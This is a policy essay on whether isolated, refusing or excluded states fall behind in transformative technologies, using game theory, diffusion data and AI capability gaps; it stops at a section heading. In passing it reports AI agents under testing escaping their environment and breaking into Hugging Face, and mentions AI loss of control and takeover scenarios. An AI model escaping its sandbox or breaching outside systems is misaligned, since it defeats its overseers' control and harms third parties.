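# Isolated and non-cooperating states: falling behind in technology, and what that does to coordination against catastrophic risk

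## Background: the technologies, the risks and the claim in two parts

Some states cut themselves off from foreign trade and knowledge, some refuse to join international safety agreements, and some are kept out by other states. A safety agreement is any arrangement between states, binding or not, that limits a dangerous activity or obliges them to report, inspect or share information about it. According to a two-part claim, states that isolate themselves or refuse to cooperate fall behind in transformative technologies, and their lag weakens the world's ability to prevent catastrophes.

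Either part of the claim can be true without the other. The first is true and the second false if isolation holds a country back but leaves it too poor and badly equipped to endanger its neighbours, since the other states may then have one government fewer to persuade. Even if isolation makes no difference to technology, a lag with some other cause may still do harm. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report of November 2026. Most of those poorer countries have not isolated themselves, but they lack money and trained people.

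AI also supplies a case of refusal without lag. In November 2026 President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States leads the world in "superintelligence", his administration's word for advanced AI, and that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* recorded. China comes next, about six to seven months behind by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

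### Transformative technologies and catastrophic risks

A transformative technology is one whose wide use changes how much states produce or how much force they can use. Steam power and electricity changed production, and nuclear weapons changed force. In August 1945 one aircraft with one bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima, and from then on counting a state's divisions and warships no longer showed what it could do to an enemy. Modern biology's tools for reading, editing and synthesising genes change production in medicine and farming, and a state could also use them to make weapons. AI may change both production and force, though how much is still partly a forecast.

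A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm to a large part of humanity. Examples are a war between states with large nuclear arsenals and a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, whether someone releases it on purpose or it escapes from a laboratory. Another is loss of control of AI, in which capable systems act against the intentions of the people who run them and those people cannot stop them. The fields overlap. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, found that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

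Some of these risks are better understood than others. Physicists can calculate what a warhead does to a city, but nobody can calculate the effects of an AI system that designs its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which starting such a process would make sense. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from repairing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not send probes out to take over most of the universe. Conitzer attributes this range to the members having quite different outcomes in mind, and he doubts that anyone yet has a clear framework for choosing between them. Estimates of the danger from AI therefore vary enormously,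 and the choice of estimate matters a good deal to what follows.

All of these risks are externalities, meaning costs or benefits of an action that fall on someone other than whoever took it. The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, though far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, is an example. The Soviet Union ran the reactor, and the fallout came down over much of Europe. Chatham House, the London policy institute, credits the disaster with prompting the development of international norms on nuclear safety and openness about accidents.

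States left to themselves take too much of this kind of risk, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a project brings the state that runs it a gain of 1 and exposes each of the 193 members of the United Nations to the same expected loss, *r*. The state benefits on balance as long as *r* is below 1, but the world as a whole loses once *r* passes 1/193, or about half of one per cent of the gain. Any project between those two values benefits the state that runs it and harms the world on balance. Real losses would not fall so evenly, but the two thresholds are far enough apart that the problem would remain even if losses were quite uneven. A state that holds back to prevent such harm bears the whole burden of doing so and gets only a small share of the benefit, so each government is tempted to benefit from others' restraint without holding back itself, which economists call free-riding.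 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, drew the usual conclusion for AI in September 2026, writing that safeguards will need international cooperation to be effective because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

### Two games about restraint

Whether states can cooperate depends on what each expects the others to do, and game theory is the mathematics of such choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable for this reason, but it need not be good for anyone.

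In the example below, two states, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their work on a dangerous technology or race for it. In each cell, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are Conitzer's, multiplied by four to remove the fractions. He wrote them for two companies or countries deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

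| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 0 by doing the same and 1 by racing. If B races, A gets −3 by showing restraint and −2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get −2 each, although each would get 0 if both showed restraint. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. A promise of restraint does not help, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep its own.

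In the next case, a state that races alone gets −1 instead of 1, and everything else stays the same.

**Assurance game**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B restrains, A now does better to restrain (a payoff of 0 rather than −1). If B races, A still does better to race (−2 rather than −3). There are two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Each state will restrain only if it trusts the other to do so.

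In the assurance game, whether A should restrain depends on *p*, the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraint brings A an average of 3*p* − 3 and racing brings *p* − 2, so A should restrain if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing brings 3*p* − 2, which is always 1 more than restraint brings, so A should race however much it trusts B. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, applies the assurance logic to the two countries, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

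A penalty or a change in the danger itself could change the number that separates the tables. If other states could reliably impose a penalty of 2 on whoever races alone, they would turn the first table into the second. To model the danger, Conitzer gives a racer a benefit of 1 and lets *r* stand for the expected damage that one racer does to each of the two players. If the damage from two racers adds up, a lone racer gets 1 − *r*, the player who held back gets −*r*, and two racers get 1 − 2*r* each. With *r* at 3/4, this is the prisoner's dilemma above. He gets an assurance game by both raising *r* to 3/2 and assuming that the second racer adds no danger, as would be the case if the technology either ends in disaster no matter who builds it or never does.

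Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these extremes but does not work out the middle case. If the second racer adds a fraction *s* of the damage that the first one does, two racers get 1 − (1 + *s*)*r* each. A state no longer gains by racing alone once *r* is above 1. If its rival races, however, racing remains the better reply until *r* reaches 1/*s*. With *s* at one half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for *r* between 2/3 and 1 and an assurance game for *r* between 1 and 2. Above 2, each state restrains itself whatever the other does. So merely coming to believe that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought can move governments from a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises are worthless, to an assurance game, in which trust is enough.

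It also lowers the amount of trust they need. In Conitzer's assurance game, where the second racer adds nothing, restraint is the better choice for a state when *p*, the probability it assigns to the other side showing restraint, is above 1/*r*. That means *p* must be more than two-thirds when *r* = 3/2, but only more than one-tenth when *r* = 10.

Conitzer suggests that people can end up in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game out of habit. He imagines two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both have always lit tiny candles without incident, but one day the shops have only very large ones. Each tenant would give up candles if the other did, but each expects the other to carry on and sees no point in sitting in the dark if the house is going to burn anyway. Similarly, AI developers have pushed ahead for years with systems that could do limited harm, and each expects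 the others to continue.

Writers on AI disagree about whether the United States and China face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, is the rational choice for each state. That can be true in an assurance game but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An opinion article in Mint, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, sets out the opposing view that a pause would not last because each country desperately fears falling behind the other. Seeing the two states race does not easily show which game they are in, since mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's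 dilemma they help only if detected cheating is punished.

Both tables also assume that the two states are equals and that each chooses once, at the same time. A state that is behind in technology has less to lose from some choices and more from others, and the second part of the claim depends on that difference.

### The position in late 2026

These questions have become urgent because AI is advancing fast and no agreement binds the states that lead in it. Bengio and colleagues report that between early 2025 and early 2026, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from those taking a human programmer under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour. By November, Conitzer wrote that it had become very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would call safely out of reach. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into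 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and a safety executive still at the company put the chance above 10 per cent, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him without helping to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", while 22 political leaders, none of them American or Chinese, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic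 of Finland, 2026), which asks for mandatory testing and perhaps a new international institution but not for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries have agreed to exchange testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents, but neither commitment limits what they may build.

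## Kinds of outsider: isolated, refusing and excluded states

The two-part claim groups states that isolate themselves with states that refuse to cooperate, although a government can do either without the other. It also leaves out states that never chose to be outside an agreement.

### Five conditions that look alike

Economic isolation means closing borders to goods, people and knowledge. Its fullest form is autarky, in which a country tries to live on only what it produces. Tariffs alone are not autarky. Helleiner (2021), in *The Return of National Self-Sufficiency?*, distinguishes autarkists, who want as few economic links with other countries as possible, from neomercantilists, who restrict some imports to help domestic firms grow strong enough to compete on world markets.

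A government can also close its borders to goods but leave them open to knowledge. The German philosopher Johann Fichte proposed roughly this in 1800. His ideal state would replace gold and silver with a currency that nobody could exchange abroad, and its only foreign trade would be barter between governments. It would also control travel, but scholars and artists would still cross borders so that the country did not stagnate. Engelbert Kaempfer, who had lived in Nagasaki in the 1690s, preferred the stricter policy of Tokugawa Japan, which kept out foreign customs as well. Helleiner notes that even Kaempfer admitted that foreign commerce brings useful ideas in medicine and the mechanical arts. Engineers who can read foreign journals may be able to copy a machine that their country refuses to import, instead of having to invent it again.

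Political isolationism concerns alliances and commitments, not trade. *The Myth of American Isolationism* (Braumoeller) defines it as a state's voluntary abstention from security politics in a region where it could exert control. A state too weak to exert control in a region therefore does not count as isolationist there. Burma had no influence in Europe for centuries, but observers called it isolationist only when it withdrew from the politics of its own region in the 1960s. An isolationist state may be very active elsewhere, as Britain was in Africa and Asia in the late nineteenth century while it avoided alliances on the European continent.

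A refusing state could join a particular agreement but decides not to. That decision is a poor guide to the rest of its foreign policy. Braumoeller points out that foreign policies can substitute for one another, so a state that avoids alliances may be building up its own forces for the same purpose. A refusing state may even share an agreement's aim and object only to its terms.

A state is excluded when other states decide to keep it out. The British politician William Harcourt drew this distinction in 1896, contrasting isolation caused by the world's unfriendliness with isolation caused by not wanting alliances. Braumoeller classes South Africa during the Cold War as isolated but not isolationist, because it wanted to take part in international politics but would not change its conduct enough for other states to let it. States can exclude a country from an agreement by turning down its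 application, or from a technology by imposing sanctions or export controls. Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, which restricts China's access to the technology but does not stop it from joining agreements on AI.

Chosen and imposed isolation often occur together. Geldenhuys's *The Politics of International Seclusion* (1991) found that modern authoritarian governments which isolated themselves commonly faced ostracism too. Cambodia went from chosen to imposed isolation within a few years. The Khmer Rouge closed the country after taking power in 1975, with a slogan about building with its own resources. Vietnam's invasion replaced them in 1979 with a new government that many states refused to recognise. Geldenhuys's *Isolated States* measures both kinds of isolation by a country's memberships of international organisations, official visits and international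 censure, among other things. Censure helps to tell the two apart, since a country could have few memberships for either reason.

Finally, a government may lack the diplomats, specialists or money to take part. In 2024 a United Nations report looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were parties to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, to none. This count mixes incapacity with exclusion, because some of the initiatives came from clubs such as the G7 and the G20, which other states cannot simply join. Votes are also hard to interpret. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly appointed the members of a scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded vote, and the totals do not show which of them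 stayed away on purpose. A poor state may also lose its vote, because the UN Charter removes it from members that fall two years behind with their contributions. At the time of the panel vote, Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to get back under that limit.

### The United States between the wars, and three other hard cases

The most famous example of isolationism, the United States between the world wars, was also a technological leader. In 1929 its factories built more than four-fifths of the world's motor vehicles. It never joined the League of Nations. In the final Senate vote, in March 1920, senators favoured membership by 49 to 35, seven votes short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs.

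Braumoeller argues that this was mostly a quarrel among people who all wanted an active foreign policy. Many senators would have voted to join if not for Article X, under which members promised to defend one another against aggression. Senator William Borah, one of the League's fiercest opponents, started the process that led to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. There the United States agreed to destroy 30 of the 48 large warships it had afloat or under construction, while Britain agreed to go from 45 to 20 and Japan from 27 to 10. The British accepted deeper cuts than they had wanted, largely because the Americans could credibly threaten to outbuild them. In 1924 a committee of bankers under Charles Dawes rescheduled Germany's war reparations and arranged a loan of $200 million. As a condition of the loan, France had to give up its right to impose military or territorial sanctions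 on Germany.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*, from a history of American isolationism, rejects Braumoeller's argument by name. Its proposed test is whether a state takes on lasting strategic commitments beyond its own neighbourhood, and apart from a few episodes, the United States took on none before 1941. The neutrality laws of 1935–37 support this view for the 1930s. Geldenhuys writes that they directed the president to stop arms sales to all sides in a foreign war and banned loans to them.

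Much of this dispute is about what "isolationist" means. Both sides accept that the United States traded and lent abroad on a large scale. Braumoeller's case is strong for the 1920s but weaker for the 1930s because of the neutrality laws. On either reading, the country did not lose its technological lead by staying out of the League and out of alliances. It restricted immigration in 1924 and raised tariffs in 1930, but foreign science still reached it, and so did many of the scientists who fled Nazi Germany. Geldenhuys observes that self-isolated states have tended to be under-developed and names the United States and Britain as the notable exceptions. Both were great trading nations throughout, which suggests that isolated states fall behind because they close their borders, not because they avoid alliances.

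India is a refuser that has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Until 1991 it also kept out many imports. It then opened its economy but remained outside the treaty.

Braumoeller argues that neutrality, which people sometimes mistake for isolation, concerns the direction of a state's foreign policy rather than the amount of it. Switzerland, which is neutral, joined the United Nations only in 2002, but by then it had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also lists it among the 45 states that support a new text on military AI.

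The hardest case for the definitions is a state that signs an agreement and secretly breaks it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons. Such a state is a party to the agreement and so does not count as an outsider, but it may be more dangerous than a state that openly refuses to join, because other states relax. France, by contrast, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 but announced in 1968 that it would behave as the treaty's members did. Judging how much danger an agreement removes therefore requires checking how states behave as well as which ones have signed.

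### Outsider to which agreement, and when

A state is an outsider only to a particular agreement at a particular date, and its position can change quickly. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026) reports that the United States and China both endorsed the text of the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, that only the United States endorsed the 2024 text, and that neither endorsed the text from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Later that month, both endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI in New Delhi, according to *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026). The New Delhi declaration contains no concrete commitments, which probably made it easier to endorse.

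The number of outsiders also depends on when they are counted. Pandey (2026) reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that 35 of the 85 states at the summit supported the A Coruña text. Three weeks later RSIS counted 40, and the Spanish ministry's list has since reached 45. The New Delhi declaration grew from 88 countries and organisations to 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations* (2026).

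States outside one group may also be founders of another. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela were among the states that agreed in July 2026 to set up the organization, a Chinese project. All four have been targets of American sanctions in recent years. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and deals with supply chains for chips and minerals.

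### Position in the technology and position towards the agreement

The table below classifies states by their technological position and their position towards an agreement. A capable laggard is behind the leader but could build something comparable within a few years, while a distant laggard would need a great deal of help or sacrifice to do so soon. Each entry gives the agreement and the year, because a state's cell can change with either.

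| | Party | Refuser | Excluded | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | United States: Washington naval treaty, 1922 | United States: A Coruña text on military AI, 2026 | No clear case | No clear case |
| **Capable laggard** | United Kingdom: A Coruña text, 2026 | China: A Coruña text, 2026 | China: Missile Technology Control Regime, 2004 | No clear case |
| **Distant laggard** | Kenya: A Coruña text, 2026 | North Korea: Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2003 | Cambodia: United Nations, 1979 | Laos: the seven AI initiatives, 2024 |

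China is listed as an excluded state because it applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004 and the members did not admit it. The regime is a group of states that limit their exports of missiles and missile parts. Cambodia is listed because the Khmer Rouge kept its seat at the United Nations after losing most of the country, so the government that actually ruled had no seat.

The empty cells under "Absent" are unsurprising, since a state that can build advanced technology can normally afford to send diplomats to a meeting. Technology leaders are rarely excluded either, because many of them are major powers. Wikipedia's *Pariah state* attributes to Geldenhuys the argument that major powers cannot be pariahs, because other states are unable to isolate them or force them to comply. A state can lead in one technology without being a major power, however. Taiwan makes most of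 the world's most advanced chips but has no seat at the United Nations, so it had no seat as a state at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Even Pax Silica took Taiwan's endorsement through a separate statement, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Taiwan comes closest to being an excluded leader, but the dialogue was a forum and produced no safety agreement that could exclude anyone.

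North Korea fits the two-part claim best. When it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it was poor, closed and far behind the nuclear powers, and it tested a bomb three years later. According to *Domestic and foreign isolationism in an interdependent world*, extreme isolation gives rulers more control at home but makes the state weaker and poorer, as the first part of the claim predicts. But North Korea is the only one of the nine entries that had largely closed its own economy by choice, so the other eight cannot show that isolation makes states fall behind in technology.

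The American refusal of 2026 contradicts the first part of the claim. Tanner and colleagues, citing the UN panel's first assessment, report that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. China, which has about 15 per cent, is a refusing state that does lag, but only by months, and it trades with most of the world. Kenya lags but has endorsed the text. The claim probably gets cause and effect wrong for Laos, since a lack of money and specialists would explain both its lag and its absence. When members exclude a state, as they did China in 2004, they are partly responsible for any damage to coordination.

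Whether a state harms coordination depends on more than its cell. Paraguay was the only country to vote with the United States against appointing the UN's AI panel. Paraguay on AI and North Korea on nuclear weapons in 2003 belong in the same cell, for states that are far behind and refuse to cooperate. North Korea could still build a bomb, but Paraguay has no prospect of building a frontier AI model soon, and its vote did not stop the panel from starting work.

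## What it means to fall behind

A state can be behind on one of four measures and level or ahead on another. The frontier gap is the difference between the best capability any state has and the best a given state has. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much of the technology a country uses once it has arrived, such as the number of tractors relative to the size of the economy. Conversion is how much wealth or military force a country gets from the technology it uses. North Korea makes little use of most modern technology, but it concentrated enough effort in a few laboratories and factories to build nuclear weapons.

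### Adoption lags and intensity of use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Few countries recorded the arrival of their first telephone or tractor, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later statistics. Use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If two countries are otherwise alike and growth is slowing faster in one, that country must have started more recently. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) got plausible and precise estimates for about two-thirds of their 1,278 country-technology pairs. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for only 18 per cent. Even so, the timing of adoption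 seemed to explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

A date of arrival says nothing about how widely people then use the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimated intensity as well, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out the terms that adjust for a country's income and general productivity, their equation is

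log(use) = *a* + *bt* + *c* log(*t* − *v* − *D*)

where *t* is the year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag. For a given technology, *b* and *c* are the same in every country. Countries differ in *D* and in *a*, which reflects intensity of use. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down.

The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to six for the internet. Non-Western countries used technologies about 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, a group in which the data include Japan. Comin and Mestieri also fitted trend lines by date of invention, which give the following values for a typical technology of 1820 and one of 1983:

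| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere (West = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55 |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24 |

The difference in arrival dates shrank from about 42 years to three, while the difference in use grew. Western incomes were 1.9 times those of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model of economic growth reproduced about three-quarters of that increase from these two trends. Differences in arrival dates accounted for much of the increase in the nineteenth century, and differences in use accounted for much of it in the twentieth. But the model does not explain why poorer countries use new technologies less, and the estimates rest on the 65 per cent of cases in which the method gave a usable result.

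An earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 per cent a year. This is consistent with the finding on intensity, because the study followed the same technology over time, whereas the table compares technologies of different dates. A country can steadily close its gap in telephones and still end up further behind in computers than it ever was in railways.

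The newest technologies may not follow this pattern. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo applied the same method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. They found that lags fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. The gap in intensity, which had widened for older technologies, showed signs of narrowing for the newest. These are early signs, since post-2000 technologies have at most 25 years of data.

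### Invention against diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it. His theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. The competing leading-sector account holds that a state rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. On that account, the big gains come early, while one state has the innovation largely to itself. Ding expects them to come decades later, when ordinary firms have adopted the technology, and to go to the state with the widest supply of people who can adapt it to new uses.

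In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the chemical industry, above all synthetic dyes, so the leading-sector account implies that it should have become the most productive economy. The United States did instead. Ding attributes this to American mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States in productivity. In his account, this was because computers spread further through the American economy.

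Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) uses the Soviet Union as its example of a state that could invent technology but not spread it. Ding writes that by 1970 the country spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other, and that it produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. In one comparison of countries across nine fields, it ranked first for pioneering innovations and last for adopting them throughout the economy. In 1969 the CIA concluded that average Soviet technology was behind that of the United States and Western Europe in every major branch of industry. American officials who had looked at satellites and PhDs had expected a rising technological power, but by the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

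Ding's evidence is a few cases, and the winners had other advantages. For example, the United States of 1900 had a larger home market than Germany and more oil. Much more data supports the more modest claim that a country can become rich without inventing much. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia. At any time over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's population accounted for half of all innovations. Australia, Canada and Austria were never among the great inventors but have high incomes. In a model of 63 countries, the economists attributed nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per person by 1900 to barriers that delay the adoption of foreign ideas. They estimated these barriers from data on innovation, output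 and population, so we can't tell from a barrier's size whether war, bad schools or a closed border caused it.

In a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, Ding said that his book asks how technology gave Britain its lead in productivity, which is a much narrower question than why Britain became a great power. The distinction matters for military technology because a government can build warheads without first modernising its farms and shops. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons during the same years its factories fell behind.

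Whether China has the Soviet problem is disputed. In his 2024 essay, Ding ranked it 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. He also counted 29 Chinese universities able to train AI engineers to a basic standard in 2020–21, against 159 American ones. Curtis (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, accepts Ding's theory but argues that China is ahead because it is better at building what diffusion requires, through its five-year plans at home and its Belt and Road programme of ports, railways, power and digital networks abroad. Curtis gives no figures on how many firms use AI in either country, and Ding's figures predate the current generation of AI models, so neither shows which country was using AI more widely in late 2026.

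### The advantages of arriving late

Being behind also has benefits. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a latecomer can borrow technology that the leaders spent decades developing. It can build the newest kind of plant and skip some of the leaders' earlier stages. Many African countries, for example, built mobile networks without first running landlines to most homes.

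The growth of several Asian economies fits his argument. Comin and Hobijn found that Japan's rise before the Second World War and the later rise of the East Asian "Tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) coincided with large cuts in adoption lags. Postwar Japan and China also grew quickly with only modest invention of their own, according to Buera and colleagues. This does not prove that faster adoption caused the growth, because a government that improves schools and ports may speed up both.

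Most poor countries, however, did not catch up as adoption lags fell, so copying is not enough. Gerschenkron himself thought that the further behind a country was, the more it needed large banks or the state to raise the money for modern industry. A latecomer also needs access to whatever it wants to copy, and it may not get that access if its borders are closed.

### From growth rates and lags to gaps

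Suppose two countries start with the same income per person, and one grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent. The ratio of their incomes rises by a factor of 1.05/1.02, or about 1.029, each year. The faster-growing country is twice as rich after about 24 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(1.05/1.02)) and four times as rich after about 48. By the same calculation, a country with half the leader's income catches up in about 24 years if it grows by 5 per cent a year and the leader grows by 2 per cent.

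A given lag in time means a larger gap in capability when the technology improves faster. If capability doubles every *T* months and a state stays *L* months behind the leader, the leader has 2 to the power *L*/*T* times its capability. With a lag of 12 months, that is twice as much if capability doubles every year and eight times as much if it doubles every four months. If progress speeds up, the gap in capability therefore grows even when the lag stays the same.

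Catch-up time, which limits how long a leader can hold back without losing its lead, does not grow in the same way. If the leader stopped, the laggard would need 12 months to catch up in either case, provided it could keep the same pace with no new work by the leader to copy.

### The gaps in AI in 2026

The most regular measurements compare open-weight AI models with closed ones, not countries with each other. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, which was about the difference between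 OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months and seven points.

The gap is larger on some individual skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The gap was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so a seven-month lag could mean getting most of the questions wrong instead of right.

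All of these figures could be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that holds for Epoch's index, four months would be closer to eight. The same analysis notes that tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve them in a degraded form. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, puts the gap on Epoch's index at roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It describes both this index and the comparisons by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, as incomplete because they use simple, standardised set-ups instead of the software people actually use to write code with the models.

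The open–closed gap is close to ChinaTalk's estimate that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but the two measure different things, because a Chinese company can keep its best model private and American companies publish open-weight models too. For countries that develop no frontier models, the open–closed gap in one respect matters more. Kenya can download GLM-5.3 on the same day as Germany, so a lag that once averaged 45 years can shrink to months.

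A country that downloads a model still needs the chips and electricity to run it for millions of people. By Tanner and colleagues' figures, only about 10 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the United States and China. That share is not a direct measure of use, since a firm in Nairobi can rent computing power abroad. But a country that rents its computing power depends on the owner's willingness to keep supplying it. If AI follows the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found, most countries will get it quickly and the lasting differences will be in how much they use it.

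### AI that speeds up AI research

Whether recursive self-improvement would make a lag permanent depends on how it changes the time the laggard takes to match capabilities the leader already has. That delay can stay the same even as the gap in capability becomes enormous.

Suppose the leader's capability takes 12 months to double from 1 to 2, then six months to reach 4, three to reach 8 and one and a half to reach 16. A laggard goes through the same steps 12 months later. After 22.5 months the leader is at 16 and the laggard is still below 2, so a gap that was twofold after the first year is now more than eightfold. If progress then stops at 16 because energy, chips or good ideas run out, the laggard gets there 12 months after the leader. Acceleration alone therefore widens the gap but does not make it permanent. The gap lasts only if the laggard also progresses more slowly than the leader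 did at the same stage, or if the leader uses its temporary advantage to hold the laggard back.

Laggards may progress more slowly for two reasons. If AI systems replace human researchers, a country with many good scientists and few chips loses its main way of making up for the chip shortage. Leaders might also keep their best systems for internal use, which would leave rivals with less to copy. Epoch's estimate of the gap grew by one month between October 2025 and May 2026, which is consistent with slower progress by laggards but is weak evidence of a trend.

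Copying, published research and more efficient methods, however, seem to have made up for much of China's missing hardware. If progress were simply proportional to computing power, China, with a fifth of the American amount, would advance at a fifth of the speed. Its lag would grow by 0.8 months every month, or almost 13 months between January 2025 and May 2026. Chinese companies produced many of the leading open-weight models in that period, yet Epoch AI found open-weight models only four months behind at the end of it. National totals are a crude guide to what each developer had available, but the difference seems too large for that alone to explain.

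There is also some historical evidence that laggards can catch up. Buera and colleagues found that growth in other countries rises after the leading country innovates more, and that Britain, which led the First Industrial Revolution, later lost its place to the United States. But those changes took generations, and people made the inventions. The AI measurements come from years when people still directed the research, so they cannot rule out that laggards would fall further behind once computing power could do most of that work.

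## Do states that isolate themselves fall behind? The argument and the historical cases

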